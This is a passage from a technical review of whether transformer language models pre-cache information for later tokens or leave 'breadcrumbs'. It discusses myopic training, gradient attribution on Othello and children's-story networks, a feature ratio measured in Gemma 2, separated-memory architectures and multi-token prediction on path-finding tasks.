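The Pythia trend suggests that the smaller networks, which have only about a hundredth of GPT-2's weights excluding token embeddings, should have had the smaller gap. But a four-layer network can also do less computation within a single column, so it may depend more on what earlier columns have computed. The sine task was an extreme case, since two layers were not enough to compute ten sines in the column that needed them. Size could therefore affect the gap in both directions, with very shallow networks needing preparation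 and large ones having more capacity for it.

The text may also matter. A children's story keeps returning to the same few characters and objects, so a network can predict many words by finding what followed an earlier mention. An induction head does this, and myopic training may make one harder to learn, although in English its first step often helps predict the next token anyway. Web text also repeats names and phrases, but stories in simple language are generally easier to predict. A small model can't predict many tokens in web text however it uses its columns, and these tokens reduce any average advantage of preparing for later ones.

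Training length is another possible reason. Each TinyStories network went through 256,000 excerpts about four times. After 1,000 steps, a difference in loss may partly reflect how fast the two kinds of network learn. The myopic networks were behind from very early in training, which fits either slower learning or a permanent disadvantage. When Rofin and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of Othello games for 5,000 steps, myopic training was much less stable and did not reach the same performance. If myopic networks just need longer, more training would shrink both the gap of 0.76 and the gap of 0.12 for GPT-2. A smaller gap for GPT-2 would strengthen the case for breadcrumbs in that model.

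### Where the gradient stops

The two papers also describe different places at which to cut the gradient. Write $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, $h_j$ for an earlier hidden state, and $W_K$ for the matrix that turns it into a key. Then the substitute keys are

$$\text{GPT-2 and Pythia:}\;\; \tilde{k}_j = W_K\,\mathrm{sg}(h_j), \qquad\qquad \text{TinyStories:}\;\; \tilde{k}_j = \mathrm{sg}(W_K h_j),$$

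and the values follow the same pattern with $W_V$. The numbers are identical in both versions, but the training signal for the two matrices is not.

Cutting the gradient at the hidden state still lets later losses train $W_K$ and $W_V$, but with the later cut, as Rofin and colleagues describe it, these matrices are trained only through each column's attention to itself.

That restriction could be severe for the heads that matter most here, those that attend almost entirely to earlier columns. The gradient that reaches a column's own key and value is proportional to $\alpha_{ii}$, the weight with which the column attends to itself. As a head attends more to earlier columns, $\alpha_{ii}$ falls and the head's key and value matrices receive less training. When $\alpha_{ii}$ is near zero, they hardly learn anything.

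A network trained without the future gradient can still learn to use information from earlier columns. Its queries learn which positions to attend to, given the keys those columns have, and its later matrices learn to use the values they receive. This was enough for the Majority task, which only requires a uniform average over the past, but predicting the next word of a story requires more selective attention.

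The later cut therefore removes both the incentive to prepare and part of each column's ability to learn how to read. Only the incentive concerns pre-caching. By Wu and colleagues' definition, learning how to read belongs to the present column's own work, and a myopic network should keep it. The TinyStories gap thus probably overstates the value of preparation, but we don't know by how much, because neither paper trains the same network with both cuts. The argument also relies on the papers' descriptions of their methods, and the code behind the TinyStories result could differ from the description.

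Retraining the four-layer networks on TinyStories with the gradient stopped at the hidden states would take fairly little compute and settle much of this disagreement. If the gap fell to around 0.1, the choice of where to stop the gradient would explain most of the difference between the results. If it stayed near 0.76, the cause would have to be the text, the shallow network or the short training, and the GPT-2 result would look less typical of small language models. For now, 0.12 is the more reliable estimate of the myopia gap because its method matches the definition.

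### What an average can hide

Even if the gap of 0.12 is accurate, it is an average and doesn't show how individual tokens are affected. Myopic training might make every prediction slightly worse. Or it might leave 24 out of 25 predictions unchanged and raise the loss on the remaining one by 3, which is what happens when the probability of the correct token falls from 60% to 3%. In that case, pre-caching would be rare but would greatly improve the predictions it affected.

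Pre-caching could be even rarer and have no detectable effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is part of an arithmetic result that the network can predict only by starting the calculation early, and that without pre-caching the loss on that token rises by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, far too little to detect between two training runs. Yet on such text, the network would depend on pre-caching as much as Wu and colleagues' networks did in the sine task, where the average difference was also tiny when the sum was rarely needed.

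A small average gap is therefore good evidence against heavy use of pre-caching throughout ordinary text, but weak evidence against occasional use. The multiplication results make occasional use more likely, because they show that a network of the same design as GPT-2 can learn to pre-cache when this helps it predict later tokens. Finding such cases in natural text would require comparing the ordinary and myopic networks token by token to see where they differ most, for example in arithmetic, code, rhymes or the ends of long arguments.

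## Tracing where individual features came from

Myopic training can't show how much later losses contributed to a feature that a network would also have learned without them. Rofin and colleagues therefore follow individual features through ordinary training and measure how much the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient contribute to each one.

### Following a feature through training

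The method requires training the same network twice:

1. Train the network normally and keep the finished weights $\theta^*$.
2. Fit a linear probe for each feature at each layer and position of interest. The probe's weights define a direction $w$, and the projection $\langle w, r \rangle$ of a hidden state $r$ onto that direction is the value of the feature.
3. Train the network again from the same initial weights, with the same batches in the same order, so that it goes through exactly the same intermediate stages.
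4. At every step of this second run, split the gradient into its three components and calculate how far each one moves the feature toward its value in the finished network.
5. Add up the contributions over all the steps.

The second run is needed because the direction $w$ is unknown until the first run ends. Saving every gradient during the first run would remove the need for it, but would take an enormous amount of disk space.

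Step 4 relies on two definitions. The feature mismatch measures how much the feature's value on an input $x$ differs between the current network and the finished one:

$$R(x \mid \theta, \theta^*, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\langle w, r_{\theta}(x)\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}(x)\rangle\Big)^2 .$$

The influence of a gradient component $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along $G$:

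$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, R(x \mid \theta + \varepsilon G, \theta^*, w)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\, G \rangle .$$

Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a component with positive influence reduces the mismatch. The mismatch is zero at the end of training, which means that the influences must together account for all of the initial mismatch. For small steps of size $\eta$,

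$$R(x \mid \theta_0, \theta^*, w) \approx \eta \sum_{t} \big( I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}} \big).$$

Suppose a feature has the value 0.2 now and 1.0 in the finished network, so the mismatch is 0.32. In one training step, the direct component raises the value by 0.01, the pre-cached component raises it by 0.05, and the shared component lowers it by 0.01. Multiplying each change by the remaining distance of 0.8 gives contributions of 0.008, 0.04 and −0.008. Their sum is 0.04, but the mismatch actually falls by 0.039, because the method assumes that the mismatch changes linearly within each step.

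The networks in these experiments trained with Adam, which doesn't simply follow the gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average $\hat{v}$ of their squares. The first average splits neatly into three parts, but the second does not, because the square of a sum isn't the sum of the squares. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate $m$ for each component $c$ and use the same $\hat{v}$ for all of them:

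$$m_t^{c} = \beta_1 m_{t-1}^{c} + (1-\beta_1)\nabla L_{c}, \qquad G_{c} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}\cdot\frac{m_t^{c}}{1-\beta_1^t} .$$

$\beta_1$ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight in the average, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The three $G_c$ add up exactly to the step that Adam takes. They already include the minus sign, so a helpful component would come out negative in the formula for influence. The published totals are positive, so the sign must have been reversed. Positive values below mean movement toward the finished feature.

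The results depend on what counts as movement. The mismatch includes everything along $w$, so a constant shift that carries no information about the feature also counts as progress. The method also credits whichever component finally moves the feature, even if another component made that movement possible. For example, later losses might train an attention head to fetch a certain word, and the immediate loss might then train the next layer to turn that word into the feature. The immediate loss would get much of the credit, although the feature could not have developed without the later losses.

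### The dispute over Othello

Othello is a good test because its rules determine exactly what information is needed for the next token. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's only input is the list of squares the players chose. To predict legal moves, it has to compute from this list which squares are occupied and the current colour of each disc.

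Several studies found that networks trained on such lists represent the board in their hidden states. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes read the board accurately but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the poor linear results to the choice of labels. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player to move, rather than by fixed labels of black and white. With the relative labels, linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.5% from the sixth of eight layers on. Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the evidence to seven language models and reported accuracies of up to 99% without supervised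 probes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got less favorable results in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which looked only at the moves a network allows. The first test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The second uses openings that lead to different boards, and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A network trained on championship games failed the first test almost every time and found only 27% of the distinguishing continuations in the second. One trained on synthetic games scored 98% on the first and 100% on the second. Both networks had done well on the usual probes and next-move tests.

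In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a trained transformer generalises. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, fine-tuned the transformer on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the transformer generalised based on the board, it should treat two different boards independently. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. It tended to group boards that required the same next-token prediction.

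### What trained the useless squares

Rofin and colleagues suspected that this lumping came from the training signal. Only the losses on later tokens train the network to represent a disc that doesn't help predict the next token.

They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million games of random legal moves. To sort the occupied squares by whether their colour was useful for the next token, they changed the colour of one disc at a time and checked whether the set of legal moves changed. Suppose a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order, and Black is to move. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the two white discs. If the white disc next to the black one were black instead, the move would still be legal, since there would still be one white disc to trap. The colour of that disc is therefore useless for the next token, unless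 it affects some other move. The colour of the white disc beside the empty square is useful, because the move would be illegal if that disc were black.

This check can label useful squares as useless. If two separate lines each make the same move legal, changing a disc in only one of them leaves the move legal, so the check may count the discs in both lines as useless. But a predictor that ignored both lines would get the move wrong.

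Linear probes decoded the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. Rofin and colleagues think the deepest layers are probably more closely tied to the immediate prediction. They then calculated the influence of each gradient component for the 16 central squares after every fourth move. They used the same probe direction for a square whether or not it was useful, but summed the mismatch separately for the two cases. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence over all of training.

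| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-cached and shared influence are both positive. The network thus learned to represent these squares even though the immediate loss did not measurably contribute. It represents them less well than useful squares because they lack the direct signal.

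Shared influence on the useless squares was also much greater than pre-cached influence, with interval midpoints of about 6.4 and 1.8. The pre-cached figure covers only part of what later losses contributed, because the shared component includes every path that avoids the particular hidden state under study. For example, when a loss at move 30 trains the column at move 20, it changes weights that the column at move 16 also uses. This counts as shared influence for a feature at move 16, but as pre-caching for a feature at move 20.

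Myopic training removes the future gradient from every column, and probes recovered the board much less accurately from an Othello network trained this way. This suggests that later losses play a larger role than the figure of 1.8 implies. But the myopic network also played worse, and its training may have made it harder for the network to learn to read earlier columns, so this comparison doesn't give an exact figure either.

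All the Othello results come from a single training run, so the intervals don't measure variation between runs. Rofin and colleagues call the influences quite noisy and found that they changed over the course of a game. The direct component generally became less important relative to the pre-cached one in later moves. This is surprising because fewer moves remain to prepare for, and the researchers say it needs more experiments. They also left out the squares around the edge. A disc in a corner can never change colour, so the results there could be quite different.

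### How coherent the board representation is

The influence results help reconcile the two sides of the dispute. A probe can have high average accuracy and still do worse on squares that don't currently matter. A network that represents those squares more weakly will also tend to confuse boards that differ only in those squares, and Vafa and colleagues found this confusion in their 2025 fine-tuning test.

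The same paper contains good evidence that much of the remaining information is usable. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict, after each move, whether the board held more black or white discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Every disc counts equally toward this answer, so it would be hard to reach that accuracy if the network had discarded the squares that don't affect the next legal move.

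The missing direct signal on useless squares explains why a network treats different boards as the same, but not why the championship network in the 2024 study also treated identical boards as different when the players had reached them by different moves. The quality of the games may matter more, since the network trained on synthetic games hardly ever made this second mistake. Championship players choose among legal moves for strategic reasons, so a network trained on their games may also learn habits of play that depend on the order of the moves.

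The synthetic network could have achieved its near-perfect score without storing a complete board in every column. Later columns still have access to the list of moves, so the network may work out a neglected disc only when that disc becomes important. Probing one column and testing the network's moves measure different things, so a network could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the direct component causes the network's tendency to group boards by legal moves. Their results support this explanation, but they did not apply the fine-tuning test to their own network. They also could not remove the direct component to see whether the grouping disappeared, because a network without the immediate loss would not learn to play.

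### Grammar and position in a story

English has no rule that sorts features into useful and useless, but the influence method still works if a probe can find the feature. Rofin and colleagues applied it to the four-layer networks they had trained on children's stories, the same networks whose loss rose so much under myopic training. They chose 20 grammatical features and one feature of the story as a whole.

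The grammatical features were the ten most common parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb. The other feature was the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Each network received only a 64-token excerpt from a random place in a story, so it couldn't find this position by counting tokens and had to infer it from the text, for example from whether the characters were being introduced or learning their lesson.

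For both kinds of grammatical feature, direct influence was significantly greater than pre-cached influence in all four layers. This is plausible because knowing the current word's part of speech helps a great deal in predicting the next word. A noun or an adjective is likely after "the", and a verb is likely after "she". Later columns may also use this information, but the immediate loss is enough to train the features.

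Position in the story showed a different pattern. Direct influence was greater in the first layer and, by a narrow margin, in the last, while pre-cached influence was greater in the two middle layers. Pre-cached influence on the feature also began only after a certain point in training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit was forming. Earlier columns may pass on partial estimates of position, which would help later columns because no single word shows how far the story has progressed.

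These comparisons leave out the shared component. Grammar helps predict the next token almost everywhere, so the shared weights would learn it from the immediate losses at many positions. This shared learning might contribute more at any one position than the direct or pre-cached component does. "Mainly direct" therefore means only that the direct component is larger than the pre-cached one. The evidence for a contrast between simple grammar and more complex properties of the text is also limited, because only one feature represents the complex properties. A feature that tracks which character owns the ball, or what someone has promised to do, would better test whether pre-caching supports coherent stories.

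### A ratio for finished models

Retraining a large language model just to trace its features would be far too expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore developed a substitute that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature from the hidden state at position $i$ and measure how much this changes the model's predictions of the next token and of later ones. If $P_j$ is the model's prediction for token $j$ and $P'_j$ is its prediction after the removal, the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

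$$d_j = \sum_{x} P_j(x) \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P'_j(x)} .$$

It is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The ratio $Q$ compares the total change in later predictions with the change in the immediate one:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}} .$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by a total of 0.10, $Q$ is 5. The higher $Q$ is, the more the model uses the feature for later tokens rather than the next one.

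So far $Q$ describes only how the finished model uses a feature. To connect it with training, Rofin and colleagues show that it approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. Imagine a network that matches the finished one except that the feature's value is off by $\Delta$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the hidden state $r$ with respect to the weights, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $r$, where $c$ stands for either the immediate loss or the sum of the later ones. Both gradients reach the weights through $r$, so the chain rule gives

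$$\nabla_\theta L_c = J^\top g_c, \qquad \nabla_\theta R = \Delta\, J^\top w, \qquad I_c = \Delta\, w^\top J J^\top g_c .$$

The next step is to treat $JJ^\top$ as a factor common to both influences, so that it cancels in the ratio. This leaves $\Delta\, w^\top g_c$, which is roughly how much the loss rises when the feature moves away from its proper value. If the finished model's predictions match the true probabilities of the text, the average rise in loss equals the divergence $d_j$. Dividing the later divergences by the immediate one gives $Q$.

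The cancellation is the least secure step because $JJ^\top$ is a matrix, which describes how easily training can move the hidden state in each direction. The immediate loss and the later losses may pull the hidden state in different directions, and the matrix can amplify one pull more than the other. $Q$ would then still correctly describe how the finished model uses the feature, but not the ratio of the two influences.

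The other approximations are less serious for small changes. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is then twice the true value, but this error affects both parts of the ratio equally, so it cancels. However, removing a strongly active feature is not a small change, and no real model predicts text perfectly.

Even if the approximation held exactly, it would describe only the last stage of training. A feature may first develop because it helps with the next token and later become more useful for other purposes. Its $Q$ would then be high even though the immediate loss created it. The ratio also doesn't measure circuit sharing, since it compares only the two components that pass through the hidden state in question.

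### What the ratio finds in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues calculated $Q$ for features in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. Theirs had 16,384 features for layer 15. For each feature, they collected varied passages in which it was especially active, set it to zero at its most active token, and compared the model's predictions with and without this change over ten further tokens. They excluded features whose removal had little effect on any prediction, which left 14,565.

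A language model wrote a short description of each feature after seeing text that activates the feature. The following examples give an idea of the range.

| $Q$ | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | Web page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.66 | Terms related to poverty and marginalised communities |
| 757 | Colons and other punctuation marks |
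| 13,711 | Programming terms, especially in class and method definitions |

The low value for "An" makes sense, because the article strongly restricts the next word and matters less after that. Code features appear at both ends of the range. To test this pattern, Rofin and colleagues had another language model use the feature descriptions to identify those concerning code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to the values of $Q$ for these formal features and another to the values for the rest. The spread was $1.63 \pm 0.03$ for formal features and $1.23 \pm 0.02$ for the others, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5.1 in $Q$ for the first group and 3.4 for the second.

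Formal features are therefore more likely to have extreme ratios, both high and low. Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching is needed for tasks that resemble running a formal procedure, such as keeping track of a program's structure, which fits the high ratios. The low ratios suggest that code also contains many features whose use is almost entirely immediate.

Another explanation is that code often leaves no choice about the next token. If a closing bracket is certain, removing a feature hardly changes that prediction, so the denominator of $Q$ is close to zero. For the highest ratio in the table, if the later changes added up to 1, the change in the next prediction would be only about 0.00007. A ratio this large reflects the small immediate effect more than how much the feature helped later. The final score averages over several passages, so a single passage with a near-certain next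 token could dominate it. This doesn't rule out pre-caching, but it makes the size of the highest ratios hard to interpret.

To remove a feature, Rofin and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with the autoencoder's version of it, according to their detailed description. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce the hidden state perfectly, so its errors would also change the predictions unless the comparison run contained the same errors. If it didn't, $Q$ might mostly reflect these errors for a feature with only a weak effect.

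A separate experiment, which doesn't rely on the automatic descriptions, gives some support to the link with code. Rofin and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time while Gemma generated short texts without a prompt. Strengthening high-$Q$ features led to more code and punctuation, but they found no such effect for low-$Q$ features. The experiment doesn't show which losses trained the high-$Q$ features.

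### Look-ahead and pre-caching in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues tested whether the features that best predict later tokens also have a high $Q$, as they should if pre-caching is the main explanation for look-ahead.

They trained a linear map $W$ that turns Gemma's hidden state at one position into a vector from which the model's own output layer can predict a later token. They trained one map for each distance, up to five tokens ahead, on general text from the Pile. A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in the hidden state by how strongly the map responds to them. Let $V_r$ contain the top $r$ directions. For a feature with direction $w$, the overlap with these directions is

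$$\cos A = \frac{\lVert V_r^\top w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

The overlap is 1 if the feature lies entirely within the directions that the map uses most and 0 if it lies entirely outside them. Rofin and colleagues ranked the features by this overlap and by $Q$, and the two rankings were negatively correlated for every map. Features that Gemma uses mostly for later tokens tended to contribute less to look-ahead than those it uses mostly for the next one.

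They call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead comes from similarities between the features that different predictions require. This conclusion is reasonable for the short-range look-ahead that linear maps can detect in general text. In a passage about cooking, for example, a feature that makes "salt" likely next also makes "pepper" more likely soon afterwards. The immediate loss is enough to explain such a feature, and a linear map can easily use the feature.

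The result is much weaker evidence about how much Gemma pre-caches. A prepared feature may be essential for a later prediction without predicting the later token by itself. In the sine task, for example, no single stored sine revealed a later answer. The mark in Conditioned Majority helps a later column find the right token without revealing which token it will be. In both cases, later columns have to combine the prepared information with other information before it affects the output. A linear map that reads a single column can't do this, so it would tend to miss such features even if the model relied on them heavily.

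The map may also favour direct features, because its result passes through the same output layer that Gemma uses for the next token, and features that already influence that layer are easy to reuse. A feature stored in the hidden state for an attention head in a later column to read may have a completely different form. Part of the negative correlation could come from this difference in format, and that part would be weak evidence about which losses trained the features.

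Training on general text introduces another bias. The map improves most by learning frequent relationships, so its strongest directions will reflect common topics and phrases. Training does little to make it respond to a rarely active feature, however well that feature predicts a later token when active. The correlation weights all features equally, but this can't restore information that the map never learned to use.

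$Q$ can also miss rare preparation. If the autoencoder has no separate feature for a partial result in a multiplication, there is nothing to remove. Even if it has one, the ten-token window may end before the answer begins. Preparation is most likely to matter in cases like these. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude from their path-finding tasks that models with ordinary next-token training can behave non-myopically when a task requires it. The trend Wu and colleagues found across model sizes is another reason for caution, since Gemma 2 2B is slightly smaller than the largest model in their experiment.

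A more sensitive test would measure both quantities on text that is likely to require preparation, such as long multiplications or programs where an early definition determines a much later line. It would need a window long enough to include the answer and a way to detect features that become predictive only in combination. If features with a high $Q$ still contributed little to predicting the answer on such text, the case for breadcrumbs would be much stronger.

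## Architectures and objectives that change the incentive to prepare

Redesigning the transformer is another way to test the two explanations. If current and later predictions compete for the same hidden state, giving each its own hidden state should lower the loss. If breadcrumbs fully explained why activations carry information for later tokens, the same features would be best for both uses, and separating them would help only through the added computation.

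### A separate slot for memory

Monea and colleagues built a network of this kind, the State-Prediction Separation transformer. They insert the same special token after every text token, so each position has two columns, which use the same weights. The first, the input slot, reads the text token. The second, the prediction slot, predicts the next token, and only its output counts toward the loss. Later columns can read every earlier input slot but only the most recent prediction slots, normally those of the last 64 positions, so the input slots are the network's only lasting memory.

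In "The keys to the cabinet", the input slot at "keys" can mostly carry information that later columns will need, such as the fact that the noun is plural, while the prediction slot next to it computes that "to" is likely to come next. The separation is incomplete. The prediction slot reads the input slot, so the loss on "to" trains both, and losses at nearby later positions also train the prediction slot.

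Monea and colleagues trained five sizes of this network on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Because the second slot adds computation, they also trained two control networks that have it but don't separate the roles:

- **Double memory** keeps both slots of every position permanently readable.
- **Delayed state** keeps only the prediction slots as lasting memory, so the same slot has to predict and remember. It uses as much computation and lasting memory as the separated network.

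The table shows how much each design lowered the loss on held-out text compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | Double memory | Delayed state | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | −0.034 | −0.021 | −0.042 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | −0.030 | −0.029 | −0.048 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | −0.038 | −0.037 | −0.058 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | −0.042 | −0.045 | −0.067 |
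| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | −0.047 | −0.048 | −0.068 |

The separated network did best at every size, and its advantage over the ordinary network grew with size, from 0.042 to 0.068. The delayed-state network's advantage grew by about the same amount, so the difference between the two stayed at about 0.02, and the growth seems to come from the extra computation. It doesn't show that the two roles compete more strongly in larger models, so it adds little to the evidence from Pythia that pre-caching increases with size.

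Only the remaining 0.02 could reflect competition. That happens to be how much Wu and colleagues improved GPT-2's current predictions when they freed its columns from preparing for later ones. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that the roles interfere only slightly.

Even the 0.02 may not come entirely from separating the roles. Every prediction slot starts from the same vector, so its keys and values in the first layer contain nothing about the text. The delayed-state network therefore can't use its first layer to look up a word from more than 64 positions back, whereas the separated network can. The double-memory network doesn't have this limitation, but the separated network still beat it by 0.008 to 0.025. Monea and colleagues attribute this to permanent prediction slots having to do both jobs again. But the double-memory network could also have learned to ignore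 its old prediction slots, which would have made it equivalent to the separated one. Its attention may instead have been harder to train because it had twice as many columns to search.

Experiments with the 131-million-parameter network suggest that breadcrumbs matter too. The separated network did best when later columns could read the prediction slots for a short time, and worse when they couldn't read them at all. Some of the work a column does for its own prediction is apparently useful to nearby later columns.

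### Where the gradient goes

To see whether the design changed what trains each slot, Monea and colleagues compared the gradient from later losses with the gradient from the immediate one. For a slot $p$ at position $i$ and a distance of $k$ positions, the ratio is

$$r(p,k) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p}\, \ell_{i+k} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p}\, \ell_i \rVert},$$

where $\theta_p$ is that slot's copy of the weights. They averaged it over 8,000 positions, for distances of up to 512. At every distance, the ratio was higher for the separated network's input slots than for an ordinary transformer's columns, and lower for its prediction slots. In the delayed-state network, the ratio stayed low for the prediction slots, although these were its only lasting memory.

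The design partly guarantees this result. An input slot affects the immediate loss only through the prediction slot, which may shrink the ratio's denominator. The ratio can therefore be higher even if later losses don't train the input slot more strongly in absolute terms. For this reason, Monea and colleagues also tested how much the trained networks depend on their memory by limiting it to the last 64 positions. This raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated network as in the delayed-state network, so the separated network makes more use of what it stored further back.

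All the results in the table come from single training runs on one collection of text. Monea and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, but only for the 131-million-parameter networks and with half the training data. The separated network's advantage was 0.050 over the ordinary one and about 0.015 over each control, which is more than the variation between seeds can plausibly explain. The separated network also needs up to twice the computation per training token. With equal total computation, the ordinary network did better until the total reached about $2 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, above which the separated one did better.

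If the remaining advantage does come from separation, that is evidence against a pure breadcrumbs account, because the best hidden state for predicting the next token would then differ slightly from the one most useful to later columns. But it wouldn't show that the input slots predict later words, since the information they store can help later columns without predicting any particular word.

### A task that next-token training fails to teach

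The separated network changes where preparation happens, but like an ordinary transformer, it still has to learn from next-token losses which preparation is useful. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task on which this learning fails. In the task, several paths lead away from a start node and never meet. The prompt lists all their connections in random order and names the start and goal, and the model has to write the path between them.

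Suppose the paths are S → A → B and S → C → D, and the goal is D. The correct answer is S C D. Only C is hard to predict, because the network has to trace the path back from D to find it. The network can then predict D by looking up the connection that begins with C. During training, the text always contains the correct C by that point, even if the network would have predicted A.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and a non-transformer model called Mamba on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ paths they found the right one only about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end,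 even if it didn't lead to the goal.

The future gradient was intact throughout this training. In the example, the loss on C reaches every column in the prompt, so it could in principle train the column at D to store that C comes before D. The loss on D also reaches the column at S, but it doesn't train that column to trace the path, because the lookup can predict D from C alone. Once the network has learned the lookup, this loss and its gradient almost disappear. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradient starvation.

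The loss on the first step remains high, at $\log d$, or 0.69 for two paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this loss gives little guidance toward the solution, because tracing a long path takes several operations in a row, and one wrong operation makes the result no better than a guess. For example, with ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and getting four of the five steps right would not lower the loss. Under their assumptions, the time needed to find the solution grows exponentially with path length.

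Even small transformers learned the task when they wrote the answer backwards, from the goal to the start. Each step then requires only one lookup, which the immediate loss can train. The network had therefore been capable of the individual steps, but ordinary training gave it no way to learn them in combination.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the failure as a reason to doubt next-token training for planning in general, and suggested that it might also affect story writing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this because minor changes to the task make it learnable with next-token training. Without these changes, small transformers failed even on a nine-node graph with 100 million examples.

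One change was to hide or replace some of the answer tokens that the network receives as input during training, while keeping the next token as the target. On a path S → C → E → D, if C is hidden, the network can't find E by looking up what follows C. It can still find E by tracing one step back from D, which is the first half of the work needed to find C. The network can therefore learn part of the problem before it has to solve all of it. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard mainly because it lacks such intermediate problems, and that preventing the lookup isn't strictly necessary. This method still became less reliable as the graphs grew.

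Another change was to list each path's connections in order, though still mixed with those of the other paths. This also made the task learnable, so part of the difficulty comes from columns only being able to read to their left. The network has to combine two connections that meet on a path differently depending on which is listed first.

Next-token training also succeeds when the network has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the individual connections of one very large graph and on complete paths to some of its end nodes. Given only an end node, the networks could often write the path to it even if they had never seen that full path. The learned vectors for the nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, including between nodes that had never appeared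 together. Finding the first step may therefore take a single operation on these vectors instead of a long chain of lookups.

These results make it unlikely that next-token training fails at planning in general. But the failure on the original task, like that of standard fine-tuning on multiplication, shows that a future gradient allows pre-caching but doesn't guarantee it. On the original path task, myopic and ordinary training would presumably both end in guessing, so the myopia gap would be close to zero even though preparation could solve the task.

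### How predicting several tokens can help

Multi-token prediction gives the network a more direct reason to work on later tokens. It adds output heads, each of which uses the hidden state at position $i$ to predict a token a different distance ahead. With $k$ heads, the loss at that position is

$$\ell_i^{\,\mathrm{multi}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_m(x_{i+m} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

After training, the model can generate text one token at a time using only the first head. The other heads' losses are computed at column $i$ itself, so their gradient is direct rather than pre-cached, in Rofin and colleagues' terms. Predicting later tokens becomes part of the column's own task, whether or not later columns use those predictions.

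Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They also used a binary tree, where every node along the path has two continuations, so the model can't cheat by working out the next node from the previous one. Next-token training on the tree improved as they added data or parameters, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its benefit isn't limited to preventing the cheat.

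To explain the benefit, they analysed a simplified transformer with two attention layers on the smallest version of the task. The prompt lists the connections, then the goal, then the start. In the earlier example it might be "S A C D A B S C D S", and the network has to predict C next. Two steps solve the problem:

1. In the first layer, each column reads the token just before its own. The last column receives the goal, D, and the column at D in the connection "C D" receives C.
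2. In the second layer, the last column searches the connections for D and fetches the C stored there.

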